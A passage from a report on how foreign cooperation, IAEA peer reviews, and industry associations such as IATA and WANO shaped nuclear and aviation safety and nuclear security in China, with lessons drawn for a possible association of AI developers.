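The computer codes took longest because they needed approval from several parts of the US government. Dunn Lee warned that codes for the design and performance of nuclear fuel were particularly sensitive.

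She expected China to gain most from help in reviewing the design, and the NRC to gain most from watching construction, since China would build the reactor well before the United States did. One of the two inspectors, Bradley Davis, was due to spend most of a three-month posting at the Sanmen construction site. The NRC also invited Chinese inspectors to join its visits to factories in Italy, Sweden and the United States that made or tested AP1000 parts, according to its *Draft Meeting Minutes of the March 16, 2010, Meeting* (2010). Westinghouse planned to send 120 people from the two Chinese AP1000 plants, including managers and reactor operators, to shadow their counterparts at American power stations for two months, which Johnson's *Foreign Trip Report on United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff Visit* (2010) described as a way to learn American best practice. Pan writes that lessons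 from the Chinese projects later informed the construction of two AP1000s in Georgia.

In the *Memorandum of Further Cooperation* that the two regulators signed on 25 May 2010, each agreed to cover its own costs. Paying for the exchange caused none of the trouble that the FAA had with its liability clause.

China's review of the AP1000 "relies on the work done by the NRC", according to slides by Tappert (2010), *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. This saved a young agency much work, but Chinese reviewers might miss whatever the Americans had missed. Decades earlier, NRC commissioner Richard Kennedy had worried that a country with little capability of its own might treat any favourable American remark as proof that its plant was safe. The NRC had certified the AP1000, but in March 2010, with construction at Sanmen already under way, it was still reviewing the design of the shield building,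 the outer structure around the reactor. Chinese officials were asking for the findings. Four months later, IAEA reviewers recommended that China's nuclear safety regulator improve its ability to check safety analyses independently.

Chinese officials also adopted an American list of inspections and tests that a new plant must pass, and made it a condition of the licence. Tappert noted it was unclear how they would carry out the inspections and tests, and Johnson reported the NRC inspectors in China were starting to explain how the Americans did them. As with the airline rules, China could adopt the text before its staff knew how to apply it.

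### What an accident could cost

In mid-2010 China had 11 reactors in operation and 28 under construction, and the government was raising its target for 2020 to 80 gigawatts. State-owned companies were building all the new reactors, largely with cheap loans from state banks. The government could therefore have lost its money, its electricity supply and its hopes of exporting reactors because of an accident at one plant.

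The Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011 showed how easily China's nuclear programme could stop. Afterwards, Beijing suspended the construction of new plants, ordered safety inspections of every plant in operation or under construction, and set aside plans to build inland. It allowed coastal construction to resume in late 2012 but cut the target for 2020 to 58 gigawatts. *Nuclear Safety in China* (2019), published by China's State Council Information Office, lists 28 large reactors launched under the 2006–2010 plan, but only 12, plus one pilot project, under the next.

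After nine months of inspections, officials concluded that the risks were under control but set deadlines of 2012, 2013 and 2015 for improvements. Plants needed better protection against flooding, emergency water supplies, mobile generators and closer monitoring of the pools that hold used fuel. Some of these measures address what went wrong at Fukushima, where a tsunami cut off power to the reactors' cooling systems.

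In *China's Response to Nuclear Safety Post-Fukushima*, a Cambridge working paper by researchers in Hong Kong, Lam, Cheung and colleagues (2018) used the state press to study whether Chinese leaders really became more worried about safety after the Fukushima accident. They collected 1,082 articles on nuclear power from three state-run English-language newspapers, covering the three years before the accident and the two years after it. They then used software to compare how often words appeared in each period, which words appeared together and which themes they formed.

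Words about safety became much more common in the newspapers after Fukushima. "Nuclear power" had appeared most often alongside words about construction, but after the accident it also appeared alongside words about accidents and safety. Plant construction was no longer one of the three main themes. Investment and capacity remained prominent, and the newspapers increasingly presented nuclear power as a way to fight climate change. The researchers concluded that official concern about safety had surged but the commitment to nuclear power had not weakened.

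This is weak evidence of what officials privately thought, though it fits a government that wanted to protect its building programme. Newspapers everywhere wrote more about nuclear safety after Fukushima, and these three were published partly for foreigners. The halt in construction is better evidence, because it delayed the government's own building programme.

After studying newspapers, Lam and colleagues examined China's nuclear safety performance. They found strengths in reactor design and operation, but also too few safety professionals, a weak safety culture, too little openness, and responsibilities spread across too many agencies.

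### What the peer reviewers found

The IAEA's peer reviews are the best outside test of the regulator's authority. At a government's invitation, senior regulators from other countries spend about two weeks comparing its regulatory system with IAEA standards, interviewing staff and watching inspections.

The 2010 team found a comprehensive set of rules but doubted that the regulator had enough people. It had 59 staff at its headquarters, about 200 in regional offices and about 230 in its technical support centre, and it expected eight applications a year to build new reactors. The government had promised to increase the total to 1,000 within two or three years and 2,000 by 2020. The reviewers questioned whether the regulator could find enough experienced people that quickly, partly because the nuclear industry paid better.

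The reviewers also found limits on the regulator's independence. The law on radioactive pollution listed promoting nuclear energy among its purposes. Reports to the IAEA's system for sharing lessons from reactor incidents came from the China Atomic Energy Authority, which oversees the industry, without input from the regulator. The reviewers recommended that the regulator take over the reporting.

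A smaller team returned six years later. By then China had 32 reactors in operation, and the government had given the regulator more money and staff. In the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to China* (2016), the reviewers judged that China had fully dealt with 30 of the 39 earlier recommendations and had acted promptly and effectively after Fukushima. They still wanted a law stating unequivocally that the regulator was independent. An IAEA team had noted plans for such a law in 2004. China passed its Nuclear Safety Law in September 2017.

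The most recent full review ended on 11 July 2025. Its leader, Mark Foy, a former head of Britain's nuclear regulator, called China's regulator "strong, competent and trusted". The 24-member team praised the regulator's use of AI tools in decision-making and oversight, and its regular meetings with industry heads (IAEA, 2025). The team also recommended a documented process for planning inspections and a comprehensive programme for overseeing safety culture, both fairly basic for a regulator of this size.

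The shortage of staff was still a concern, and it was one of two policy questions that the reviewers discussed with Chinese officials. China now had 59 reactors in operation, 32 under construction and 21 more planned. Foy said the regulatory field would need many more professionals in the coming years. The regulator has grown since 2010, but it also has more reactors to supervise.

Peer reviewers can establish whether a regulator has the legal powers, staff and procedures it needs, but in two weeks they will find it harder to tell whether its officials would refuse a powerful state company. A case where the regulator had kept a finished reactor shut against a ministry's wishes would be better evidence.

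### Expansion before safety?

Christopher Ford, then the US assistant secretary of state responsible for nonproliferation, took a much harsher view in his June 2019 speech *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China*. He argued that Chinese officials had favoured expansion over safety and that the industry had grown faster than regulators could handle. He had heard the regulators' work described as closer to "construction management services" than to safety oversight, much like American regulation before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. He also accused all three big state nuclear companies of wilfully cutting corners on design and testing. His one documented example was a company that had rejected a training programme recommended to help qualify a new Chinese reactor design.

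Ford had a reason to present the Chinese industry in the worst light, because he was defending the strict limits on nuclear exports to China that the United States had introduced the previous October and urging other countries to be similarly cautious. But his point about overstretched regulators agrees with what the IAEA's reviewers found in 2010 and what Foy's team said six years after the speech. The claim that officials put growth first fits less well with the halt after Fukushima and the lower target, and one rejected training programme does not show that three companies cut corners as a matter of policy.

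The American government remained willing to help China with nuclear safety. Under the Department of Energy's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China*, officials would normally approve new transfers of technology for operational safety after checking the recipient and the expected benefit. Five months after Ford's speech, NRC staff were in Beijing for a workshop on using risk estimates in regulation, according to the International Regulatory Development Partnership, an NRC programme.

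The operating record seems to favour Ford's opponents. The Chinese authorities say that none of the country's power reactors has had an event rated 2 or higher on the international scale, which runs from 1 (an anomaly) to 7 (the rating for Fukushima). Each country rates its own events, however, so the record depends on honest reporting. China does publish some detail. Its *Seventh National Report Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2016) lists operating events from 2013 to 2015 and includes performance figures from WANO, the reactor operators' association.

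Even a perfectly honest safety record would show little about the risk of a severe accident. China had 3 power reactors in 1994, 11 in 2010, 32 in 2016, 54 in 2022 and 59 in 2025. If the number rose steadily between those dates, they have run for about 670 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had three severe accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, we would expect 0.1 severe accidents in China, and the chance of none would be about 90%. If Chinese reactors were three times as dangerous as the world average, the chance of none would still be about 74%, so a clean record is likely whether or not Ford is right.

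### What the nuclear case adds

Chinese airlines kept crashing after a decade of American courses. China's nuclear power program offers no similar way to separate the effect of foreign help from that of the government's own incentive to prevent accidents. Foreign help began before the first reactor opened, and the government had a great deal to lose from an accident from the start.

Fukushima suddenly made Chinese leaders more aware of how much harm an accident could do, and it also taught engineers everywhere new lessons about flooding and backup power. Because incentives and know-how improved at the same time, either could explain the plants' new generators and flood defences.

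Staffing is the clearest exception. Chinese officials have known since at least 2010 that their nuclear safety regulator needs more experienced people, and foreign reviewers have said the same. More courses abroad would improve its existing staff's skills, but only the government can raise their pay or slow reactor construction until the regulator has enough people.

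## How industry associations pressed airlines and reactor operators to improve

A national regulator supervises companies in its own country, but an accident can harm companies elsewhere. After the accident at Fukushima, a plant run by a Japanese company, Chinese companies could not start building new reactors for more than a year. Airlines and reactor operators therefore have a stake in the safety of foreign companies. In each industry, they try to protect that stake through an international association that reviews its members.

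Jeffrey Ding and Dennis Li's theory of these associations (Review of International Political Economy, 2026) concerns industries in which one firm's accident damages every firm. Stronger firms lose money when a weaker one has an accident, so they have reason to press it to improve and to pay for the improvement, and an association lets them do both. Ding told AI2050 that much of this work in aviation and nuclear safety went through industry associations, though people often assume governments do the most important part.

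Firms need an association to fund safety improvements that may not be worth paying for alone. Suppose a $1 million training programme would cut the chance of a crash at a weak airline by one percentage point, and a crash there would cost each of fifty other airlines $10 million in lost bookings. An airline paying alone would spend $1 million to avoid an expected loss of $100,000. The fifty together would avoid an expected loss of $5 million, so the training is worth buying if they share the bill. Each would still rather let the others pay, so an association collects fees from all of them.

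If the theory is right, peer reviews can provide both know-how and an incentive to use it. Experts from a better-run company share what they know when they review a weaker one, and the weaker company wants to avoid doing badly in front of other companies. For most of the 1990s, China's airlines got the two separately, with know-how coming from Boeing's courses and incentives from Beijing, which punished people for crashes.

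### How far a bad reputation spreads

The theory depends on customers or governments blaming a whole industry for one firm's failure. *Collective Reputation in Trade* (Bai, Gazze and Wang, 2019) found that a scandal in China's dairy industry also hurt the exports of other Chinese dairy firms. The damage was smaller in countries where people knew more about which firms were involved, and new firms suffered more than established ones, which suggests that firms share a reputation mainly when outsiders cannot tell them apart.

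Reactor operators share a reputation more fully than airlines do. Few people know which company runs a given reactor, and the halt in China after Fukushima applied to every Chinese company. But passengers choose an airline by name, and Korean Air lost passengers after its crashes in the 1990s. Most of the harm from a crash probably falls on the airline itself, on others from the same country and on foreign airlines that sell seats on its flights. Ding told AI2050 that one airline's crash affects the safety reputation of every airline in the world, which may be true in a very bad year.

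### IATA's audit

IATA's main safety programme began with airlines' worries about their partners. In the 1990s, an airline that wanted to sell seats on another's flights (code-sharing) first sent its own inspectors to check that the partner would not damage its reputation. Airlines with many partners went through repeated inspections to different standards. IATA estimated that the duplication cost the industry more than $3 billion over the decade (Mills, 2016, *The interaction of private and public regulatory governance*). The IATA Operational Safety Audit, launched in 2003, replaced these inspections with one that every partner could accept. The stronger airlines were protecting their reputations, as the theory predicts, and also saving money.

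Every two years an independent auditing firm compares the airline's practices with IATA's 916 current standards, which cover management, flying, dispatch, maintenance, cabin work, ground handling, cargo and security. The airline has to correct any problems the auditors find before IATA adds it to a registry. The registry is public, but the airline decides which other companies may read the findings.

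Airlines were slow to volunteer for audits. IATA completed only 39 in 2004, and Mills describes its difficulty persuading a large part of its own membership. That autumn the FAA agreed to let American airlines use the audit to check foreign partners, which gave foreign airlines a commercial reason to take it. In June 2006 the members voted to make the audit a condition of membership. IATA (2006) announced that they had to sign up by the end of that year and complete the audit by the end of 2007. In *We Need to Do Even Better*, Giovanni Bisignani (2006), who ran IATA at the time, gave them until the end of 2008 to fix the problems it found. Mills reports that 23 airlines eventually lost their membership.

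The FAA's role complicates the theory that firms improve by pressing one another. Mills quotes the scholar Joseph Rees, who argued that private regulation works only with a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", meaning a government agency that can step in if it fails. Mills found that participation grew most after the FAA and ICAO had endorsed IATA's efforts. Although airlines designed the audit, regulators gave other airlines much of their reason to take it.

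IATA also helped weaker airlines prepare, as we would expect from the theory. It waived its management fees in 2005 and offered training and technical support to airlines in Africa and later Latin America. Bisignani wrote that IATA was contributing $3 million and that engine makers were adding to it, while Mills attributes the $3 million to manufacturers. The sum was small compared with the billions the industry had lost to duplicate inspections, and none of it was for China.

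### China's airlines take the audit

IATA opened an office in Beijing in April 1994, two months before the Xi'an crash. In August 2006 it signed an agreement with the CAAC covering safety, training, air traffic management and eight other subjects. IATA (2006) reported that all Chinese carriers had committed to the 2007 deadline and that seven from the mainland were already on the registry. By May 2007, all nine of IATA's mainland members were registered. IATA (2015) counted 25 registered airlines in Greater China, which also includes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan.

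China Southern took the audit partly for commercial reasons. The airline was joining SkyTeam, an alliance that includes Delta and Air France, and SkyTeam admitted only airlines that had passed. Travel Agent Central's *China Southern Receives IATA Nod* reported that the airline had been working towards registration since April 2006 and was due to become a full member of the alliance in the second half of 2007. Membership brought China Southern connecting passengers, so failing the audit would have hurt its business as well as its reputation.

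The CAAC's head, Yang Yuanyuan, used the state's authority to support IATA's projects when they suited him. The clearest example is electronic ticketing, which is unrelated to safety. IATA wanted airlines to stop using paper tickets, and Yang made the switch a national project. The share of electronic tickets in China rose from 0.2% to 60% in 19 months. An industry association can set standards and deadlines, but unlike the CAAC, it cannot order Chinese airlines to meet them.

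IATA urged the CAAC to build the audit into its supervision of airlines. The CAAC eventually did so for foreign airlines that share codes with Chinese ones, and its guidance on checking them now refers to the audit (IATA, 2026). A foreign airline may therefore need to show a Chinese partner the same certificate that China Southern had to show SkyTeam.

### Peer review at nuclear plants

Reactor operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989 to prevent another Chernobyl. Its main tool is the peer review, in which experienced staff from other members' plants visit a power station and watch how people work. Ingemar Engkvist, then WANO's chief executive, said in World Nuclear News' *In Quotes* that this "is not an inspection", because the reviewers compare a plant with the industry's best practice rather than with national regulations. They leave recommendations and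 later check that the station has an effective plan for acting on them.

A Chinese plant can therefore satisfy its own regulator and still learn that it is well behind a plant in Finland or South Korea. Because the visitors run reactors themselves, they can also explain how their stations solved the same problem, including details that nobody wrote down.

WANO has reviewed plants more often since Fukushima and now aims to visit each one every four years, with a follow-up after two (WANO). It also reviews the companies that own the plants. After a peer review, WANO gives the plant a numerical safety score relative to the rest of the world's nuclear industry and shares it in confidence with the company's chief executive, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). The chief executive can move money and staff, so a poor score may help a station manager who has spent years asking for more maintenance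 staff.

A plant can deteriorate considerably in four years, so WANO now also collects about 60 indicators from each of its more than 400 reactors every quarter, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*. WANO's chief executive, Naoki Chigusa, gave the example of a growing maintenance backlog, which can show that a plant is declining before anything breaks.

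WANO also reviews new reactors before they start up, which matters most in China, where companies are building dozens. It opened an office in Shanghai in November 2021, three years after the United States tightened its limits on nuclear exports to China. Companies could evidently still work together even as dealings between governments became harder.

| | IATA's audit | WANO's peer review |
|---|---|---|
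| Who carries it out | An independent auditing firm | Staff from other operators |
| How often | Every two years | Every four years, with a follow-up after two |
| What the reviewers compare | The airline with 916 standards | The plant with the best practice in the industry |
| What the public can see | Whether the airline is on the registry | Neither the report nor the rating |
| What follows a bad result | The airline must correct the findings or lose its registration and its IATA membership | The chief executive sees a low rating, and WANO follows up its recommendations |

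### Why the results stay private

To explain WANO's secrecy to AI2050, Ding imagined a plant with a poor safety record. Its managers might not send in data for comparison with other plants if they knew the public would see it, but they would be more willing if only their peers would see it. Ding thinks that private naming and shaming seems to work better in the dangerous industries he has studied than the public shaming used in campaigns on subjects such as sustainability.

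The history of airline incident reports partly supports him. In the early 1990s, British Airways set up a scheme that let staff report mistakes without fear of reprisal. According to Mills, the number of reports rose from 2,500 in 1992 to more than 8,000 in 1999, similar to the rise at Shanghai Airlines. A newspaper reader could easily have concluded that British Airways had become three times as dangerous. IATA, which took over the exchange of such reports among airlines, shows the data only to airlines and safety regulators, partly to prevent that misreading.

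Secrecy can keep safety lessons even from companies inside the industry. WANO posts its review results on a members-only website, and WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) points out that companies building their first reactor may not have joined yet. These companies would learn a lot from other plants' early mistakes. The IAEA runs similar reviews when governments invite it. Once a government agrees to release the results, people in the nuclear industry can get them on request, including results from as far back as 1991.

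Data sharing within an industry can also leave regulators out. Mills traces a 2014 European Union law partly to complaints that Europe's aviation regulator could not see all the data that airlines were sharing with one another. The law required airlines to send authorities their preliminary analyses of incidents. IATA objected that staff would report less if they thought a regulator might punish them. That worry is reasonable, but an industry that simply wanted to avoid oversight could raise the same objection.

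The public cannot check how well the associations work. If WANO had been giving a Chinese plant low ratings for ten years, people living nearby would have no way to know. China publishes some of WANO's performance figures, but the government chooses which. Ding said the associations' limited transparency also makes them hard to study.

IATA also puts public pressure on some governments. In June 2006 it named the Democratic Republic of Congo, Swaziland, Equatorial Guinea and Sierra Leone as states whose supervision of airlines worried it. It also criticizes governments that do not finish accident reports. By its count, governments had completed only 63% of the reports due on accidents between 2019 and 2023, and the figure for North Asia, which is mostly China, was 67%.

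Private shaming seems best where the weak firm has to supply the evidence, and public shaming where others already have it. Only an airline's own staff can report a near-miss that nobody else saw, and shaming them publicly would stop the reports. Outsiders, however, can see for themselves when a government has not published a report.

### Did the audits make airlines safer?

Audited airlines have accidents less than half as often as unaudited ones. IATA (2023) reported that audited airlines had had 1.40 accidents per million flights since 2005, compared with 3.49 for unaudited airlines. In 2025 the rates were 0.98 and 2.55. There were 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights that year, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not show that the audits reduced accidents.

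Much of the difference could come from the types of aircraft the airlines fly. Turboprops, the propeller aircraft common on short and remote routes, had 4.08 accidents per million flights in 2025, while jets had 1.03. IATA's figures imply that unaudited airlines made about 8 million of the year's flights and that turboprops made almost 4 million. If unaudited airlines had flown all the turboprops, and each type of aircraft had been equally safe whoever flew it, the unaudited airlines would have had about 2.4 accidents per million flights and the audited ones about 1.0, very close to the actual rates. Audited airlines fly turboprops too, so this calculation exaggerates the effect of aircraft type, but it shows that the raw comparison is weak evidence that audits make airlines safer.

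IATA's members were also safer than the world average before the audit could have had much effect. In 2005 they lost 0.35 aircraft per million flights, less than half the world rate of 0.76, and by June 2006 only 89 of the 261 members were on the registry. People at IATA used to say that every well-managed airline would meet the standards, and many members evidently met most of them already. Dropping the 23 airlines that didn't pass would also have improved the members' average without making any flight safer.

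The audit came to China too late to explain the main improvement, the steep fall in deaths after 1994. It also can't explain the start of the long run without a crash after Baotou, since only seven mainland airlines were on the registry almost two years after that crash. Bisignani said in Beijing in May 2007 that global standards were "at the core of this success" and mentioned the audit next. The dates don't support giving the audit that much credit, although airlines preparing for it may have fixed some problems before the auditors came.

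Chinese airlines are now much safer than the average audited airline. North Asia had 0.16 accidents per million flights in 2025, about a sixth of the rate for audited airlines worldwide. This suggests that the audit is not the main cause of their safety, since airlines that pass it elsewhere would then be about as safe.

The audit may have done more to maintain standards than to raise them, because an airline has to pass again every two years, whoever runs the CAAC. How much that helps depends on how much the auditors catch, and they used to miss a good deal. In 2025 IATA carried out 229 audits of a newer kind, which concentrate on each airline's greatest risks. These checked fewer standards than conventional audits but found, on average, twice as many failures to meet them.

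Outsiders cannot make even the crude comparisons for WANO that are possible for airlines. Nearly all reactor operators belong to it, so there is no group of non-members to compare them with. China's first nuclear power stations began commercial operation after WANO was founded, so there is no Chinese record from before it either. The best evidence would be WANO's ratings, which would show whether weak plants improved after their reviews and whether they improved faster than other plants. WANO could release old ratings without naming the plants and do little harm to the trust it depends on.

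### When the members are rivals

Competition weakens the theory's central incentive. After a crash, other airlines lose some passengers who stop flying and gain some who switch from the airline that crashed. A strong airline therefore has a selfish reason to help a weak competitor only if it expects to lose more than it would gain from a crash. Code-share partners have a clearer interest in each other's safety, because an airline may have sold tickets for the partner's flight that crashes. This may be why IATA's audit grew out of code-sharing. Most reactor operators supply their own country's grid and gain no customers when a foreign plant shuts down, so operators in different countries hardly compete.

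Airlines that do compete have still shared safety information, but they needed a host that did not compete with them. Other carriers asked British Airways to let them exchange incident reports through its software, and the exchange began in 1999 with the names removed. British Airways worried about its legal position if another airline's data became public, and in 2001 it handed the exchange over to IATA. By 2013, 177 airlines were contributing, and they submitted more than 160,000 reports that year.

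It also helped that the information had little commercial use. A report about a confusing runway sign at a distant airport will save a competitor from an accident but won't win it any passengers. AI developers considering a similar association would have to worry that some of what they shared could improve a rival's product.

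## What the Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security taught and what changed

Nuclear security has no accident record by which to judge whether American help worked. The help came mainly from laboratories that work on nuclear weapons, so both governments had reason to be wary from the start.

### From accounting lessons to weapons laboratories

China joined the IAEA in 1984. That September, Robert Keepin of Los Alamos National Laboratory travelled there to arrange cooperation on safeguards, the measurements and records by which a country shows that its nuclear material is where it should be. According to Hecker, the laboratory's former director, Chinese scientists took American courses on keeping national accounts of nuclear material, and American scientists lectured in China on instruments that measure the uranium or plutonium in a container without opening it. By July 1994, five Chinese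 specialists had finished long stays at Los Alamos or Brookhaven, another national laboratory. Hecker credits them with laying the foundation of China's safeguards system, which they applied first to the power stations at Qinshan and Daya Bay. So few people could have that much effect because China had only two nuclear power stations.

On his first visit to China, in March 1994, Hecker toured the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research centre in Beijing, and found safety and security practices there "lax or non-existent". He knew Russia, where the Soviet collapse had put nuclear material at risk, and had expected similar turmoil in China. Instead, he judged that Chinese sites suffered from years of isolation and a lack of expertise.

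That diagnosis called for teaching. Hecker proposed that American and Chinese weapons laboratories work together directly, as American and Russian laboratories already did, and the State Department approved this in July 1994. In October he took four colleagues to Mianyang, home of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. His hosts listed eight fields for joint work, including lasers, shock waves and computational physics. Only one concerned safeguarding nuclear material or preventing the spread of weapons.

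American officials wanted nearly the opposite. They worried about Chinese spying and about China's links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea, so they limited the programme to nonproliferation and safeguards, and a group from six agencies checked every contact. Hecker had wanted to begin with basic science because he thought it built the trust that security work needs. The Americans were offering the Chinese academy help with what it regarded as a minor part of its work. Hu Side, who headed the academy in the 1990s, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 staff worked on protecting and accounting for nuclear material.

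The two sides held workshops from 1996 and began joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 they spent a week at the China Institute of Atomic Energy showing Chinese officials and nuclear companies how locks, sensors and records could work as one system. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher on Chinese nuclear policy, writes in *China's Nuclear Security* (2016) that the programme was meant to create interest in better security by showing what a modern system could do. The organisers evidently thought Chinese officials needed persuading as well as teaching.

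### The break of 1999

In 1998 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox began investigating sales of missile and space technology to China, then widened the inquiry to the nuclear weapons laboratories. In January 1999 the committee concluded, in a report that was classified at the time, that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced warheads. That March, newspapers reported a breach at Los Alamos.

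A separate panel under Admiral David Jeremiah was more measured. It concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying and that this had probably sped up parts of its later work, but that China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. Hecker adds that the panel pointed to the value of scientific contacts for safety and nonproliferation. Few in Washington paid attention to that part. American agencies discouraged contact, and the Chinese government broke off all dealings with the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept working with its Chinese counterpart on power reactors throughout.

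In January 2004 Hu told Hecker that he wanted to resume cooperation. Hu's superior, General Qian Shaojun, required a letter from a senior American official that called the past cooperation both legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks headed the US nuclear security agency, the part of the Department of Energy that looks after American warheads and helps other countries protect nuclear material. He could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The demand was partly personal, because Chinese media had spread the spying charges and even friends and relatives of the scientists who built China's weapons believed the weapons were copied. No American administration sent the letter. The weapons academy mostly stayed out of later cooperation, although people on both sides had wanted to resume and knew what they wanted to work on.

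Civilian cooperation resumed. In January 2004 the two governments agreed to work together against nuclear terrorism, and in May 2005 the China Institute of Atomic Energy hosted a second demonstration. Arian Pregenzer, a scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, wrote in *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* (2011) that for this demonstration American and Chinese experts jointly evaluated the protection of two of the institute's facilities, and designed and installed an outdoor field for testing sensors. Later workshops covered likely attackers, weak points and dishonest employees.

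The 2005 demonstration took place at the same institute as the 1998 one and covered much of the same material. This may mean that the lessons of 1998 had not spread far on their own, or that the technology had advanced and both governments wanted a public event to mark the restart of cooperation. The accountants trained in the 1980s and 1990s had kept their jobs and skills, so some know-how survived the break.

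### Who built the Center and who paid

Obama and Hu Jintao announced the Center in 2010 at the first of the Nuclear Security Summits, where national leaders pledged to protect nuclear material from terrorists. The two governments signed the agreement in January 2011, and that November the China Atomic Energy Authority set up the State Nuclear Security Technology Center to build and run the site. Builders broke ground in October 2013, a year later than Pregenzer had expected. The Center opened on 18 March 2016, thirteen days before the last summit began.

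According to Hui Zhang, the United States and China split the costs of the centre. The US Department of Energy supplied equipment for training people to protect and account for nuclear material. The Department of Defense supplied equipment for environmental testing, a mock emergency operations centre and a training facility for armed response forces. China paid for the construction, the remaining equipment and the running of the site. Five American national laboratories took part, including Sandia, and Pregenzer wrote that the test facilities would largely follow Sandia's. American and Chinese officials wrote the lesson plans together.

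The new operator also changed where the Chinese authorities got their advice. The China Atomic Energy Authority had relied mainly on the China Institute of Atomic Energy, which it also regulated, for technical support on security. A body of its own gave it experts who did not work for a site under inspection. Hecker reports that the institute served as the Center's main technical arm in the 2010s, so the separation was incomplete. The authority could still get a second opinion, though, which makes a regulator harder to mislead.

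### What a trainee learns

The Center trains nuclear security staff from across the Asia-Pacific region. According to Thorpe (2026), trainees test security equipment, practise detecting intruders, drill as armed response teams and learn to intercept smuggled material. The American equipment was also meant for lessons in accounting.

Most of the physical security training rests on the principle that guards have to arrive before the intruder finishes. Suppose a sensor on the outer fence detects an intruder who needs eight more minutes to get through the doors to a vault. The guards take one minute to check the alarm and five to get there, so they arrive with two minutes to spare. If the fence sensor fails and the first alarm comes from a door three minutes from the vault, the guards arrive three minutes too late. A thicker fence would not have helped, because nobody would have known the intruder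 was cutting it.

Detection, delay and response therefore have to work together, and Chinese regulators now require operators to design them that way. Trainees can learn the arithmetic from a book, but outdoor sensors are harder, because guards soon start to ignore a fence sensor that reacts to every gust of wind. A test field lets trainees see how a sensor behaves in bad weather, or when someone crawls under it, before a power station buys two hundred of them.

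Accounting for material starts with a simple sum:

unexplained difference = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Accounting for nuclear material is easy at a power station, where staff can count fuel assemblies. It is much harder at a reprocessing plant, where workers dissolve used fuel to extract plutonium and have to measure liquids and powders. Hui Zhang explains that the measurement error for a year is typically about 1% of the plutonium that passes through. For the plant China was then planning, which would handle 200 tonnes of used fuel a year, the error would be about 20 kilograms. Chinese rules apply their strictest protection to any stock of 2 kilograms or more. An employee could steal that much in small amounts over a year without the accounts revealing it, so the plant also needs cameras, radiation detectors at every exit and a rule that nobody works alone with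 the material.

### Courses and results

Courses, lesson plans and equipment are outputs. Security depends on whether guards at real sites respond faster, whether the accounts of nuclear material would reveal a theft, and whether inspectors find faults and get operators to fix them. When the Center opened, Xinhua reported a figure of about 2,000 trainees a year, but this was the Center's capacity, not its attendance.

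The best public description of Chinese nuclear sites is a report Hui Zhang published the month the Center opened. It draws on interviews with Chinese experts, many of them anonymous. Because it describes the conditions the Center started with, it can't be used to judge what the Center achieved.

China had already improved a good deal. Experts at China's nuclear safety regulator told him that the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars from a dedicated fund since 2010. Power stations had installed radiation detectors, biometric checks and video monitoring at their entrances. In July 2014 officials made an unannounced inspection at Daya Bay but did not publish the results. Most of this money was Chinese, but American experts had been running workshops for years by then, so the timing doesn't show whether know-how or incentives led to the improvements, just as it didn't for the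 airlines after 2002.

Other findings show that equipment achieves little when staff see no point in it. At some enrichment plants, guards knew what the detectors at the gates were for but switched them off to reduce wear. Some managers doubted that stronger security was worth the money. Some operators played down or hid faults to keep a good record and avoid punishment, much as Chinese pilots had done with hard landings.

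The rules were also incomplete. Since 2008 China's nuclear safety regulator has told each operator to plan against a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers the site must be able to defeat. But China had no national minimum for these threats, so each site wrote its own description. Li Ganjie, who headed the regulator, acknowledged in 2008 that plans made this way might not stop a large, organised and well-armed group.

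The IAEA has recommended realistic mock attacks on working nuclear sites since 2011, but no Chinese rule required them. The Center would stage such exercises on its own grounds, which trains guards but cannot reveal a camera's blind spot or a sticking gate at a particular plant. American experience suggests that mock attacks find problems that other tests miss. Security also failed in the United States, where protesters broke into the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, a major nuclear weapons site, in July 2012.

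In December 2010, operators ran China's pilot reprocessing plant in Gansu with real used fuel for the first time and stopped after ten days. They could not account for a very high share of the material. Plutonium can stay behind in pipes or escape measurement, so this does not mean that anyone stole it, but they could not have ruled out theft from their accounts. Hui Zhang also noted that the plant, unlike a power station, sold no electricity and depended on the government for money to hire good staff and buy sensors.

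### Inspections, laws and scores since 2016

Outsiders officially reviewed China's nuclear security once after the Center opened. Xi Jinping had promised at the 2014 summit to invite an IAEA advisory mission, and an eight-member team spent two weeks in China in 2017. The team studied the laws, met officials from the police, customs and energy agencies, and visited one power station, Fangjiashan. It judged that China "maintains strong and sustainable nuclear security activities" (IAEA 2017). It also made recommendations, but the IAEA did not say what they were, as Nuclear Engineering International pointed out.

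This is weaker evidence than the IAEA's reviews of the nuclear safety regulator, which stated how many earlier recommendations China had dealt with. Publishing the number of security weaknesses China had fixed would not help an attacker, although publishing a list of weaknesses would. The team's leader, Joseph Sandoval, came from Sandia, which had helped to set up the Center. He was well qualified to judge the system but not fully independent of it. Theft is also least worrying at a power station, where the fresh fuel is not enriched enough for a bomb and the main danger is sabotage.

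China has been slow to update its laws. In 2016 its basic regulations on nuclear material dated from 1987 and the rules for applying them from 1990, and none of them mentioned terrorism. Officials had sent a new nuclear security regulation to the State Council in 2015 and expected approval around 2017. They expected the Atomic Energy Law, meant as the legal framework for the whole industry, in 2016, but China did not pass it until 2025. Hui Zhang did not expect the law to set a national minimum threat that sites must be able to defend against, and framework laws rarely go into such detail. Its effect on the safety of sites will depend on the regulations and inspections that follow.

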